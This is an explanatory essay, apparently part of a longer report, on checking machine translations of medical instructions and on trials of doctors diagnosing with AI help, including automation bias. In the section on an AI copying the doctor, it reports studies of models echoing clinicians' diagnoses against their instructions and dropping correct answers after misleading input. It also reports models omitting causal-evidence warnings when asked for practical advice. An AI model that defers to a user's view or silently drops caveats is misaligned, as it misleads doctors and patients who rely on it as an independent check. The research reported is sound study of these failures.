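Here N is the number of questions and D measures how similar two answers are, for example by the words they share. Ki and colleagues tested the score on medical translations that professional translators had marked for errors. A program used the score to accept or reject each translation, and its decisions matched the professionals' markings 75.75% of the time. Scoring the backtranslation directly against the original reached 68.85%, and established quality-estimation programs reached 60% to 64%. The test measured how informative the score is, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how well anyone would use it.

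The score also separated minor errors from serious ones much better when the errors were artificial than when they were natural. When the researchers had an LLM insert errors into good translations, the average score was 0.82 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for altered meanings. In the professionally marked translations, it was 0.74 for the mildest category of error and 0.69 for the most serious. The method did particularly poorly on changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

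### How backtranslation hides errors and invents them

In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, one sentence told a patient that the reason for the hospital stay was "a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed" (an IV is a drip into a vein). Google Translate's Chinese version, translated back into English, read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese marks the loss of consciousness as already past, so the translation back into English introduced the present tense "lose". "Vein injection", however, closely follows the Chinese wording. A doctor who reads no Chinese sees two odd phrases and cannot tell that only "vein injection" reflects what the patient will read.

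An error can also disappear when the text is translated back. Suppose a program translates the "bridge" in "clonazepam bridge" with the Chinese word for a bridge over a river. Translating that word back gives "bridge", so the doctor sees the word they wrote. More literal mistakes reverse more neatly. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested free online systems and found that a round trip was a poor guide to a system's quality and to whether a given text would translate well. In one of his examples, a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect.

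A program can also correct an error by producing a more likely sentence. Oksanen (2026) studied this in *INVAR-Agri* using farm machine manuals, which contain warnings and settings, much like a discharge sheet. The tests used 5,332 errors planted in translations into 24 languages. Some changed a number or a unit, and others swapped "on" for "off", removed a "not" or weakened "must" to "should". A small language model, EuroLLM, translated the altered text back into English, and a set of rules checked whether the error was still visible.

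At first, 94% of the weakened obligations were visible in the backtranslations. Oksanen then trained the model further on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might do to improve its translations. Standard measures of translation quality rose, but only 30% of the weakened obligations were still visible, and in 62% of cases the original "must" had returned. In one Estonian text, for example, used oil "should" be collected, but the backtranslation had "must". The model had learned the usual wording of manuals and wrote that instead of translating the text it was given.

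Even before this training, the backtranslation clearly showed only 70% of swapped opposites and 85% of missing negations, compared with 97% of changed numbers. These rates come from one small model, so they are not estimates for Google Translate. The question-and-answer method takes its second set of answers from a backtranslation, and Ki and colleagues expected that a high-quality system would be unlikely to mask errors and would at worst add new ones. Oksanen's experiment weakens that assumption, because the system with the better quality scores masked more errors.

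Oksanen also trained a copy of the model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Excluding deleted conditions, which the rules could not judge reliably in backtranslations, the checker's detection rate rose from 22% to 90% with training, while the backtranslator's fell from 87% to 67%. But when Oksanen examined 20 of the checker's alerts on real Finnish text with no planted errors, only one pointed to a real difference. Depending on the training run, the checker also caught only 4% to 55% of numbers that were ten times too small, an error that would matter greatly in a prescription. A simple rule that compared numbers and units, as a doctor can do by eye, caught every planted change of that kind, though it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator.

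### The experiment with doctors

Mehandru and colleagues tested whether these checks help the person who has to decide. In their study, 65 doctors judged all 28 translations without help, then judged them again with help. For the second round, 35 doctors were randomly assigned to see Google Translate's backtranslation and 30 to see a quality label. For each translation, doctors said whether they would give it to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A decision was right if it agreed with the bilingual doctors' judgement of whether the translation was adequate.

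The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each right decision adds the doctor's confidence divided by five, each wrong one subtracts it, and the score is the average over all sentences. A mistake made at confidence 5 therefore lowers the score five times as much as one made at confidence 1. As a percentage, the score runs from −100 to 100, and guessing gives about zero.

Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Backtranslation barely changed it, at 8.6 compared with 7.9 without help. All of these scores are low. A doctor who approved every translation with full confidence would have scored 7.1, because 15 of the 28 were adequate. A doctor who was right on two sentences out of three, with a constant confidence of 3, would have scored about 19.6. Someone who approved the translations with the top label and rejected the rest would have been right on 19 of the 28, or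 68%, so the doctors may have gained mostly by following the labels.

The results for dangerous sentences were very different. These are some of the sentences the researchers reported, with the share of doctors who made the right decision.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
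| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Norco for pain, no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The antibiotic and knee translations both got the middle label, for translations that keep most of the original meaning. In a prescription, the missing part could be the dose, and a general quality score gives no extra weight to medically important words. A doctor reading the backtranslation can judge which words matter. But neither the labels nor the backtranslations were enough for the painkiller instruction, which most doctors in both groups got wrong.

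### Better judgement or more rejection?

The 94% for the antibiotics doesn't show that backtranslation helped doctors tell good translations from bad, because a doctor who rejected every translation would catch every dangerous one. We also need to know how often doctors rejected translations that were fine.

Much of the effect seems to have been extra caution. The backtranslation group had higher confidence-weighted accuracy than the quality-label group on inadequate translations, but lower on adequate ones. Backtranslation also did not improve the score across all 28 sentences, as one would expect if it led doctors to reject more good translations as well as more bad ones. A good Chinese sentence can come back as clumsy English, which could easily cause the mistaken rejections. Extra caution may still be worthwhile when the alternative is a life-threatening instruction, but a patient whose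 translation the doctor rejects may go home with a sheet in English.

*Should I Share this Translation?* gives a clearer answer because it reports decisions on good and bad translations separately, before and after people received help. Its 73 participants read English but little or no Spanish. They judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, ten good and ten bad, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. The researchers excluded one participant who failed both attention checks. The table shows the share of translations people rejected, calculated from the study's counts of changed decisions.

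| Help | Good translations rejected, before and after | Bad translations rejected, before and after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 27% → 25% | 47% → 54% | 64.7% |
| LLM explanation | 27% → 31% | 53% → 68% | 69.3% |
| Backtranslation | 31% → 19% | 51% → 62% | 71.6% |
| Question-and-answer table | 22% → 15% | 54% → 69% | 76.5% |

Here backtranslation did help people tell good translations from bad ones. They rejected more of the bad translations and fewer of the good ones, which extra caution alone cannot explain. The question-and-answer table had the same effect. LLM explanations led people to reject more of both, although the increase was much larger for the bad ones. Error highlights did not significantly change accuracy, and two participants found them largely unhelpful because they appeared only on the Spanish text.

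The question-and-answer group finished with the highest accuracy, but it also started with the highest, at 65.9%. It gained 10.6 percentage points, slightly less than the backtranslation group's 11.3, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports showing people two texts or two sets of answers more strongly than it supports choosing the table over plain backtranslation.

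Explanations were also the most likely to mislead. People changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases after reading an explanation, compared with 7.2% after a backtranslation. They still rated the two equally helpful. An explanation sounds like an expert's verdict, and someone who knows no Spanish has little reason to doubt it.

The good result for backtranslation may not carry over to a Chinese discharge sheet. The researchers tested planted errors rather than natural machine errors. They started with professional translations, left five of the twenty unchanged and had an LLM make one change to each of the others, such as altering a meaning or leaving something out. They then chose examples on which bilingual judges largely agreed. A professional translation with one planted error should come back as clean English with one visible difference, whereas a translation program's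 output may have several awkward phrases, and translating it back can add more. Participants were also right about 62% of the time before they had any help. Spanish shares many words with English, and a doctor looking at Chinese characters does not have those clues.

Even with the best help, people approved about three in ten bad translations. The researchers had made nine of the ten bad ones by introducing errors they classed as critical.

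### Seeing the original is not enough

Backtranslation and question-and-answer tables both assume that people can judge whether one English text keeps the meaning of another. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice differences in meaning when both texts are on the screen. The researchers told 306 participants that a program had translated a text from English into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared both versions of the result in advance. One version was an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT-4. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified.

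People rated the more faithful version of simple stories higher for quality, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were practically the same, 5.23 and 5.21, even though the two versions differed a great deal. Of the distinct content words that appeared in either the original or the output, 45% appeared in both for the faithful version and only 14% for the paraphrase. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, since people could see the original but their ratings did not reflect how much of it had survived.

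The finding is tentative. The researchers asked participants to rate overall quality, so some may have noticed the missing content and preferred the easier text anyway. The study used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers collected ratings of the two versions at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them. A doctor also knows their own instructions far better than most people know Stoic philosophy. Still, a doctor checking a long sheet at the end of a shift might accept a fluent backtranslation that has lost a condition or a warning.

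Comparing the texts can also make people overconfident. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, studied people writing messages in a language they did not know, for example to book a hotel room. Backtranslation greatly increased their confidence in the messages but had no significant effect on translation quality. Offering paraphrases of their text raised confidence less, and quality stayed the same or fell slightly.

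These results are consistent with the experiment on COVID-19 guidance, because a person can notice that something is wrong with a translation, and reject it, without knowing what English the program would translate better. A doctor who rejects the clonazepam sentence, for example, may still not know how to reword it.

### How many errors get through?

What matters to the patient is how many of the sentences that pass a check are wrong. This depends on how many were wrong to begin with, as well as on the two rejection rates. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that 10% of a hospital's translated sentences are wrong, and that doctors using some check reject 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 sentences:

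| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 270 | 350 |
| Passed | 20 | 630 | 650 |

Of the 650 sentences that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 3%. If the check caught only 40% of the wrong sentences, 60 of them would pass along with the same 630 good ones, and about 9% of the passing sentences would be wrong. The doctors would still reject 310 sentences, nearly as many as before, with almost no benefit to the patients.

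In general, if p is the share of sentences that are wrong, s the share of wrong sentences rejected and f the share of good sentences rejected:

share wrong among those passed = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When s and f are equal, the result is p. Doctors who reject 30% of both the right and the wrong sentences leave patients with the same proportion of wrong sentences as before, and so do doctors who reject 90% of both. It therefore matters whether backtranslation helps people tell right sentences from wrong ones or only makes them more cautious.

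If the rejection rates from the COVID-19 experiment held for a text of 1,000 sentences, 100 of them wrong, about 5% of the sentences people accepted using backtranslation or LLM explanations would be wrong. The figure would be about 4% with question-and-answer tables and 7% with no help. Explanations would match backtranslation only by leading people to reject many more good sentences, about 280 of the 900 compared with 170. Real machine errors would probably be harder to catch than the planted ones, so these estimates may be optimistic.

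Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimation with backtranslation, because quality estimation did better overall and backtranslation did better on dangerous errors. How much this would help depends on whether the two checks miss different errors, and a test on a very different kind of text suggests they may not. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, with a sample deliberately weighted towards risky passages. When each method was used to select 20% of the 3,000 passages for review, backtranslation found 139 major errors, and a simpler score that did not use it found 147. Both methods found 128 of the same errors, so backtranslation found only 11 that the other method missed.

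Checks of this kind would let a doctor approve few whole sheets unchanged. In the hypothetical hospital, 65% of sentences pass, so if each sentence passed or failed independently, only about one in 75 ten-sentence sheets would pass in full. The doctor would have to reword the rejected sentences and try again, or send them to a translator. US rules already require a human to review machine translations when accuracy is essential. A translator who read only the rejected sentences would read 350 of the 1,000 and could correct 80 of the 100 errors, but patients would still receive the other 20.

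## Do doctors working with AI do better than either does alone?

A doctor who uses AI to help diagnose a patient is better able to check the AI's work than one who hands over a sheet in Chinese. The doctor can examine the patient, read the test results and recognise some bad advice. One doctor in a 2026 trial noticed that the AI had reported a fever, saw that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, and corrected the AI.

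If an AI suggests a disease the doctor hadn't considered, confirming it may take a biopsy or a specialist's opinion, and the doctor often has to act before then. The AI's average accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives the example of a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 100 out of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the program flags 95 of them and 90 of the 900 who don't, so nearly half of its positive results are wrong.

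Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI CONSILIUM* that research on second opinions can't always establish which of two doctors made the more accurate diagnosis.

Testing whether a doctor and an AI do better together requires scoring the doctor alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. Comparing the joint score with the doctor's shows whether the AI helped, and comparing it with the AI's shows whether the doctor added anything. Large trials with real patients tend to leave out the AI alone, since including it could mean letting a program make decisions about people's care. Most three-way comparisons therefore use written cases.

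### The same cases with two ways of working

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4, then the leading model behind ChatGPT. Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% over three runs.

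Each case was worth 19 points. Fifteen were for listing plausible diagnoses and giving evidence for and against each, which suits a model that writes thorough lists. Only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, so these scores are not the share of diagnoses that were right. The researchers had also refined their own prompt over several attempts, and they suggested that doctors might do better with training in writing prompts.

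In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instead changed how doctors worked with the AI. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner and tested it with 70 doctors, using the same six cases and the same scoring. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the AI's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors wrote their answers first, then pasted them in with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then show where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could then revise their answers.

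The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The AI alone scored 87% in the main comparison, with a median of 89.5%, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the doctors who used it. That comparison used only 30 of the AI's answers, five for each case, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

The trial had no separate group of doctors without AI, so the 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who know that help is coming may try less hard the first time, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. This probably didn't matter much, because the unaided doctors in the 2024 trial scored almost the same on the same cases.

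The order made little difference to the total score. The AI-first group was 3 points ahead, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. But it was 8.9 points ahead on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctor consulted the AI, and fell in 12.

### An AI that copies the doctor

The AI's second opinion was often less independent than it looked. Everett and colleagues compared doctors' first answers with 29 AI analyses made without seeing those answers and 29 made after seeing them, matched by case. The AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases when it had not seen the answers, and in 14 when it had. The share of cases in which it repeated all of the doctor's next steps rose from 24% to 52%. This happened even though the AI had been told to finish its own analysis before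 considering the doctor's.

A doctor who doesn't know that an AI leans towards the doctor's own list of diagnoses will read too much into its agreement. If the doctor has missed the right diagnosis, such an AI is more likely to miss it too, so there are fewer cases in which one can correct the other.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's reasoning affects a model's diagnoses. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. The configurations differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model diagnosed a case alone and then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, though some of that increase was copying.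 When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often than they had alone.

Models differed widely around this average. Misleading input lowered accuracy by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and by 10.4 points for GPT-5 without extra reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The copying in the 2026 trial may therefore be partly a weakness of older models. Doctors can also counter it by telling the AI that they are unsure, which recovered the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and kept the benefit of good input. A simpler precaution is for the doctor and the AI each to write down an answer before either sees the other's.

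### Doctors who turn down the right answer

Kidney specialists gained more from AI than the general doctors in the earlier trials, but fell further short of the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, mostly in France, three quarters of whom specialised in kidney disease. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, and doctors who could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5 were right 57.5%. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

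Before they saw the suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, 12 points below the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so some doctors may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. The 32-point improvement within the AI group therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate.

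In 178 of the trial's cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers (48%). Of 69 answers that were right at first, doctors changed only one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the risk of a wrong suggestion misleading a doctor may be higher than one in 69.

These doctors would have done better by accepting every suggestion, but they also knew things that GPT-5 did not. The 69 answers were about a quarter of the group's total, and GPT-5 was right on 178 of the rest, so the doctor, GPT-5 or both were right about nine times out of ten. A doctor who always knew whether to trust GPT-5's answer or their own would have beaten GPT-5 by a wide margin.

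Bentegeac and colleagues blame doctors' failure to take good advice, and cite interviews in which doctors described checking an AI's output against their own knowledge. This is sensible when the doctor knows the disease, but a doctor who has just missed it is checking with the same knowledge that produced the wrong answer. According to a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but they also gave its help too little weight, so it did not improve their average accuracy.

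People who know less about a subject may gain more from working with AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with an AI and 32.4% without. The type of decision may matter too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about treating and managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without, unlike in the 2024 diagnosis trial.

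The doctors' other resources also affect the size of the gain. In the 2024 trial, the control group could use Google and UpToDate. The kidney trial's control group had no such resources, so a large difference was easier to achieve.

### When the doctor has to ask the questions

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already interviewed the patient and chosen which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes some of that work. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In about half the consultations, a second AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors had no other aids.

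Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the AI. Doctors using the AI did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either. The AI was also not entirely working alone, since it received only the patient's replies to the doctor's questions. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

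The AI helped mainly with the difficult cases. Accuracy with the AI was 43.9 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unaided doctors in this same trial got wrong. A case that looked hard partly through bad luck would probably have gone better on another attempt, even without AI.

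The trial also separates being misled by the AI from making the same mistake independently. In the consultations where doctors could see the AI's main suggestion, it was wrong 51 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those cases (57%). The researchers also ran the AI in the background of the other consultations, where its main suggestion was wrong 47 times. Doctors made the matching error in 19 of those cases (40%) without seeing the suggestion. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points might reflect the AI's influence, but its confidence interval runs from −3 to 37. Trials that deliberately give doctors wrong advice are a better test of that influence.

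### Finding out years later

In the trials so far, the researchers had a reference answer or expert graders. In breast cancer screening, nobody knows the answer when radiologists look at the X-ray (mammogram). If they see something suspicious, a biopsy can soon show whether it is cancer. Nobody takes biopsies from the tens of thousands of women whose mammograms look clear, but a missed cancer often becomes apparent later. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

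*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used this to test a joint procedure on about 106,000 Swedish women. A randomly chosen half had the standard check, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. The table combines the trial's results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

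| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

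This method doesn't require anyone to know at the time which readings were right. Random assignment gave the two groups about the same number of cancers to find, and the researchers could wait and count the missed cancers that came to light, whether or not any radiologist had suspected them. A reliabilist would ask for this kind of evidence because it shows how a fixed procedure performs over many cases.

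About 82 women in the AI group still developed interval cancers, and nobody could have picked them out from the trial's statistics.

Most of the AI group's higher sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more). Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous several years later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

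The interval cancers provide firmer evidence that the new procedure was not much worse. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. They estimated that there were 12% fewer, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, just inside the limit.

A drawback of waiting for trial results is that the software changes in the meantime. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its AI program, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on older mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that updates the program therefore has to decide whether the trial's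 result still applies to a somewhat different procedure.

The Swedish trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives figures for a rough comparison from another study, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist with AI may have had a small advantage over the AI alone, though these figures compare each with two radiologists rather than directly with the other.

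Researchers can use stored images to test an AI alone without letting it decide about anyone's care. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a commercial program on about 258,000 old Danish mammograms and compared its results with which women had proven breast cancer and which stayed free of it for 24 months.

Later outcomes are less useful when most patients recover whatever the doctor decides. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya, whose clinicians worked either with or without an AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest.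 With failures this rare, however, an AI could improve many diagnoses without changing the failure rate much.

### What it means to beat the doctor

If doctors with AI outperform doctors working alone, a hospital has a reason to provide the AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the relevant comparison for clinical practice, since regulators require human oversight and the AI's role is to support a decision.

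But comparing doctors who use AI with doctors working alone can't show that the oversight works. Suppose an AI is right on 80 out of 100 cases, doctors are right on 60, and doctors with the AI are right on 80. The doctors might have accepted every suggestion and caught none of the AI's 20 errors, which would make their approval useless as a check. Or they might have corrected ten of those errors and replaced ten right answers with wrong ones. Their review would then catch half of the AI's errors, and better training or a better display might reduce the number of right answers they overturn. Both situations produce the same 20-point improvement over doctors alone.

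*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of doctors working with language models. In the studies that measured the doctor alone, the AI alone and the pair, the pair did not consistently do better than the AI alone.

Equal scores would not justify removing the doctor either. In written cases, the AI relies on facts a clinician has gathered and selected, and in the Madrid consultations it relied on the doctor's questions. Harmless and fatal mistakes also affect an average score equally unless the scoring gives fatal ones more weight. A doctor who made several minor answers worse but stopped one lethal prescription might be well worth having, even with a lower score than the AI's.

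A hospital that relies on a doctor's approval to keep patients safe therefore needs to know how often the doctor gives the right answer when the AI is wrong. Few of these trials report anything close to that. In the Madrid trial, doctors avoided the AI's visible errors in 22 of 51 consultations, but some of their own first diagnoses in those consultations may also have been wrong.

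## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine, and what reduces it?

Researchers can plant mistakes in an AI's advice to measure how often people catch them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

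| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and has no figures for radiologists working without suggestions. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, so the gap between the columns may be larger than the harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no AI. Sánchez adds that real systems make mistakes far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. Still, very experienced radiologists who could see the image gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

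In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for half the doctors and, for the other half, put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

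Doctors who saw unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points in the cases with errors.

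In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how experts responded to a real AI program, including its actual errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the program's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the program's wrong estimate. In 29, the program's advice corrected an expert who had been wrong.

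By this measure the program did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% also understates how often experts gave way to bad advice, because the 560 include all the cases in which the program was right or the expert was already wrong. But such estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 might have crossed the line on a second attempt without any AI. The experiment did not include a second unaided attempt for comparison.

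People also reject advice that is right. The kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions rejected more than half of those that would have corrected their mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

### Attention, trust and the cost of checking

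The oldest explanation for over-reliance is that people have limited attention. When an automated aid is monitoring for problems, they stop looking and attend to something else, especially if they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey gave this explanation in a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which Okumura (2026) summarises in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*.

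Some direct evidence comes from an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The missing mark was enough to have this effect, without any argument from the AI that the breasts were healthy.

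Time pressure had a more mixed effect on the pathology experts, who had a ten-second countdown on half the images. They made wrong reversals equally often with and without it (19 out of 280 in each case). But with the countdown, these mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it, and the experts generally moved closer to the program's figure.

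A good track record gives people a reason to pay less attention. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions, so by the eleventh mammogram the radiologists had good reason to trust the system. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43), while people who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who have stopped checking can keep trusting the system because they will not find the errors that would weaken their trust.

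People also check less when checking is hard. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to do much of the work of diagnosing the patient. Sánchez proposes this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

Skill makes it easier to check a machine's advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), including scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience did not protect the radiologists in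 the mammography experiment, so it may help only where it lets people recognise the particular mistake.

Language models write fluently, and Okumura points out that they use the same assured voice on every subject, which makes their advice more credible and gives users without specialist knowledge little basis for judging it. Okumura also gave four leading models a correlation that could not establish cause and effect, to test whether they would warn users about the weak evidence. They gave the warning in 92% to 100% of responses when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. After a follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationship, the warning returned in at least 71% of cases. People who have to act on the advice are therefore less likely to see the warning, unless they already know to ask for it.

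Finally, people may believe from the start that the system knows more than they do, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the causes of automation bias. Radiology residents gave this reason in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They cited greater trust in the AI about as often as an overlooked finding when they changed a rating after seeing the AI's output, and trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only how confident they were.

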